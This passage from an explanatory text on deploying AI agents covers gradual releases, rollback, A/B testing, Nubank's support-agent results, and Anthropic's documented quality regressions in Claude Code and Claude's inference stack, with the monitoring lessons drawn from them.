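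Sending only a small share of traffic to a new version limits the harm from a fault, but the shop also takes longer to detect one. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 refunds a day and the new version succeeds 87% of the time instead of 90%. The shop would need about 1,000 runs of the new version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, assuming the old version supplies plenty of runs for comparison. At 1% of traffic, that takes seven weeks. At 10%, it takes between five and six days. A version that fails half the time would stand out on the first day at either share, so a brief release to 1% of customers mainly protects against severe faults.

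Each customer should stay with one version, because someone who wrote in twice could otherwise get contradictory answers from two agents. Each stage also needs a soak period, which is enough time for slow faults to appear. A customer expecting a refund may not check a bank statement for a week, and some harness faults appear only in long conversations or after a pause. Adding more customers to a two-hour test won't reveal a fault that begins in the third hour.

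Rollback means sending everyone back to the old version. The router can do this within seconds, but as arc42 notes, that doesn't repair the data the new version has written. If the agent has underpaid 40 customers, they remain underpaid until somebody finds their orders, which is very slow unless every trace records the version. The old version must also be able to read whatever the new one saved. If the new agent introduced a refund status of `partial` and the old code doesn't recognize it, the rollback could cause new failures.

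### A/B tests and the agents at Nubank

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. A gradual release can split users the same way, but it is usually meant to find harm before it spreads, whereas an A/B test is meant to measure whether the change helped. Cursor used an A/B test to try a more expensive model for summarizing long conversations. The model made a negligible difference to the quality of the agent's work, and Cursor dropped the idea.

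Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, has published unusually detailed results from this process. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers customers who ask where their new card is. The team used model judges to discard weak versions, released each remaining version to 1% of traffic, and then increased the share. New versions at Nubank generally start at 1% to 5% of traffic, while engineers watch satisfaction, errors and how often the agent hands a customer to a person.

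Nubank used the same method for four other agents. Satisfaction is a score from a survey taken right after the conversation, and self-service is the share of customers whose problem needed no human. All figures are in percentage points.

| Agent | Change in satisfaction | Satisfaction compared with expert staff | Change in self-service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
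| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Product explanation | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |

These gains are large, but the card delivery comparison may overstate the effect of Nubank's evaluation methods. The original agent could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could look up the delivery and send a replacement card, so much of the improvement may come from those tools. Satisfaction and self-service also need to be considered together because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing angry customers to staff, which lowers self-service. Both measures rose for card delivery, so such transfers don't explain the higher satisfaction there.

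The offline tests before release predicted the live results fairly well. The versions whose offline failure rates fell furthest, by about 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in live satisfaction, and one that barely improved offline gained almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline evaluation reduces the need for expensive live experiments.

Eleven versions of one agent are too few to support that conclusion. Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* that a team at a company like Spotify needs both offline and live results from many past changes before it can skip A/B tests and keep the risk of harming users low. The next change also has to be of the same kind as those past changes. Nubank's versions included new tools, new instructions and a new model, and a relationship between offline and live results that holds for new tools may not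 hold for a shorter prompt.

Noise can also make an offline test look less useful than it is. In Schultzberg's worked example, an offline score explains 60% of the variation in live results but appears to explain only 24%, because both measurements contain random error. A team that ignores this might abandon a useful test. Even at 60%, much of the live effect remains unpredictable, so an A/B test is still worth running for changes that could do real damage.

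### Claude Code in March and April 2026

For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The model and its API were unaffected.

| Released | Change | Reversed or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | April 7 | 34 |
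| March 26 | Cleared old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept deleting it | April 10 | 15 |
| April 16 | Told the model to keep its messages short | April 20 | 4 |

Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, and two overlapped for almost two weeks. Together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

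Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. On most tasks in Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program, but users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. On April 7, Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff.

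Anthropic's tests had measured the loss in this case, but the company misjudged how much it would matter to users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) is therefore not quite right to report that internal testing failed to catch any of the three problems. Running the same tests more often would only have measured the loss more precisely. An A/B test that tracked how often people corrected or discarded the agent's work might have exposed Anthropic's mistake sooner. The number of users who stayed on medium was a poor guide, since people often keep a default they dislike.

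**Deleted reasoning.** Anthropic intended the second change to make sessions quicker to resume after an hour's break. The cache would have expired by then, so the harness could send a shorter prompt without causing an extra cache miss. But the change introduced the harness bug described earlier, which kept deleting the model's reasoning after such a break. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current action.

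The change had passed code reviews, tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault was hard to catch because it appeared only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated internal experiment with message queues made it harder to reproduce. Another change, to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The fix came out on April 10.

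Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it. A bug is easier to find in a change already under suspicion, though both models had that advantage.

Cache misses were a usable signal of the bug. Each time the harness removed reasoning, the new prompt stopped matching the cached one, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. The company already had alerts on its cache hit rate, and Willison (2026) quoted its description of them on February 20, five weeks before the bug appeared. Anthropic doesn't mention in its account of the incident whether those alerts went off.

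An overall hit rate could easily have hidden the problem. If 4% of requests came from resumed sessions and their hit rate fell from 90% to 30%, the overall rate would fall only from 90% to 87.6%. A more sensitive alert would track the second and later requests in resumed sessions, where the fall would be 60 points. It would leave out the first request after a long break because that request should miss the cache.

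Users could also measure the change in the agent's behavior. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had moved from researching the code before editing it to editing first. A harness could track this kind of count automatically, without a grader. But the count alone can't separate the effects of the three changes, and Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her analysis.

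The third change added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wanted to make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy. It tested the line internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it chose showed a decline in performance.

Anthropic found the harm only while investigating the complaints, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line in its April 20 release. The fault here was in the choice of tests, but the timing would also have made live traffic hard to interpret. The line was released on April 16, the same day as Opus 4.7, so comparing that model's users before and after that date would have measured the combined effect of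 the new model and the new line.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt. It also plans soak periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the agent less capable, and it wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public. A gradual release should help most with the second fault, provided that resumed sessions are compared separately. Catching the third would require running the old and new prompts side by side on the same model. A service as large as Claude Code can collect enough runs to detect a 3% drop quickly, but only if its live metrics are sensitive to the kind of quality that was lost.

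### The inference faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three earlier, overlapping bugs in the software and hardware that run Claude. Anthropic's customers can't inspect this part of the system.

| Started | Fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| August 5 | A router sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts | Corrected from September 4 |
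| August 25 | A wrong setting occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Rolled back on September 2 |
| August 25 | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration | Rolled back on September 4 and 12 |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault far more common, and at its peak, in one hour on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and some had many because the router tended to send a user's later messages to the same place.

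A gradual release of the original routing code would probably not have caught this, since the serious harm began 24 days later with a different change. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that change because it seemed routine. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the compiler bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

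Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but this didn't help much because the evaluations weren't sensitive enough to detect the damage. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can succeed despite a bad response. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. User complaints are hard to interpret, and Willison (2025) remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about a declining model often turn out to be unfounded. In this case, however, Anthropic confirmed 56.5 hours of degraded service for Opus 4.1, including trouble with tool calls in Claude Code.

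The 2025 and 2026 faults had different causes but similar symptoms. Both times, overlapping changes affected different groups of users, internal tests missed most of the damage, and complaints were the first sign of trouble. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Such evaluations could reveal a routing problem, but any that didn't leave a session idle for an hour would still have missed the 2026 harness bug.

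A company that rents its model can't roll back the changes that cause faults like those of 2025. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers may change a model or the software behind it without changing its name or address. It recommends that customers write down the behavior they rely on, such as valid output in a fixed format, and test for it themselves.

For the refund shop, this could mean running 20 known orders through the live model every day, which makes 100 calls at five model calls per order. A fault that hit 0.8% of calls at random would have a 55% chance of affecting at least one of the day's calls, and the agent might well still recover and pay the right amount. If the fault hit 16% of calls, it would affect many of the 20 runs. So the shop would probably miss the fault in the early weeks but have a fair chance of noticing it at its worst. It could then switch to another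 model it had already tested, or send refunds to its staff until the provider fixed the problem.
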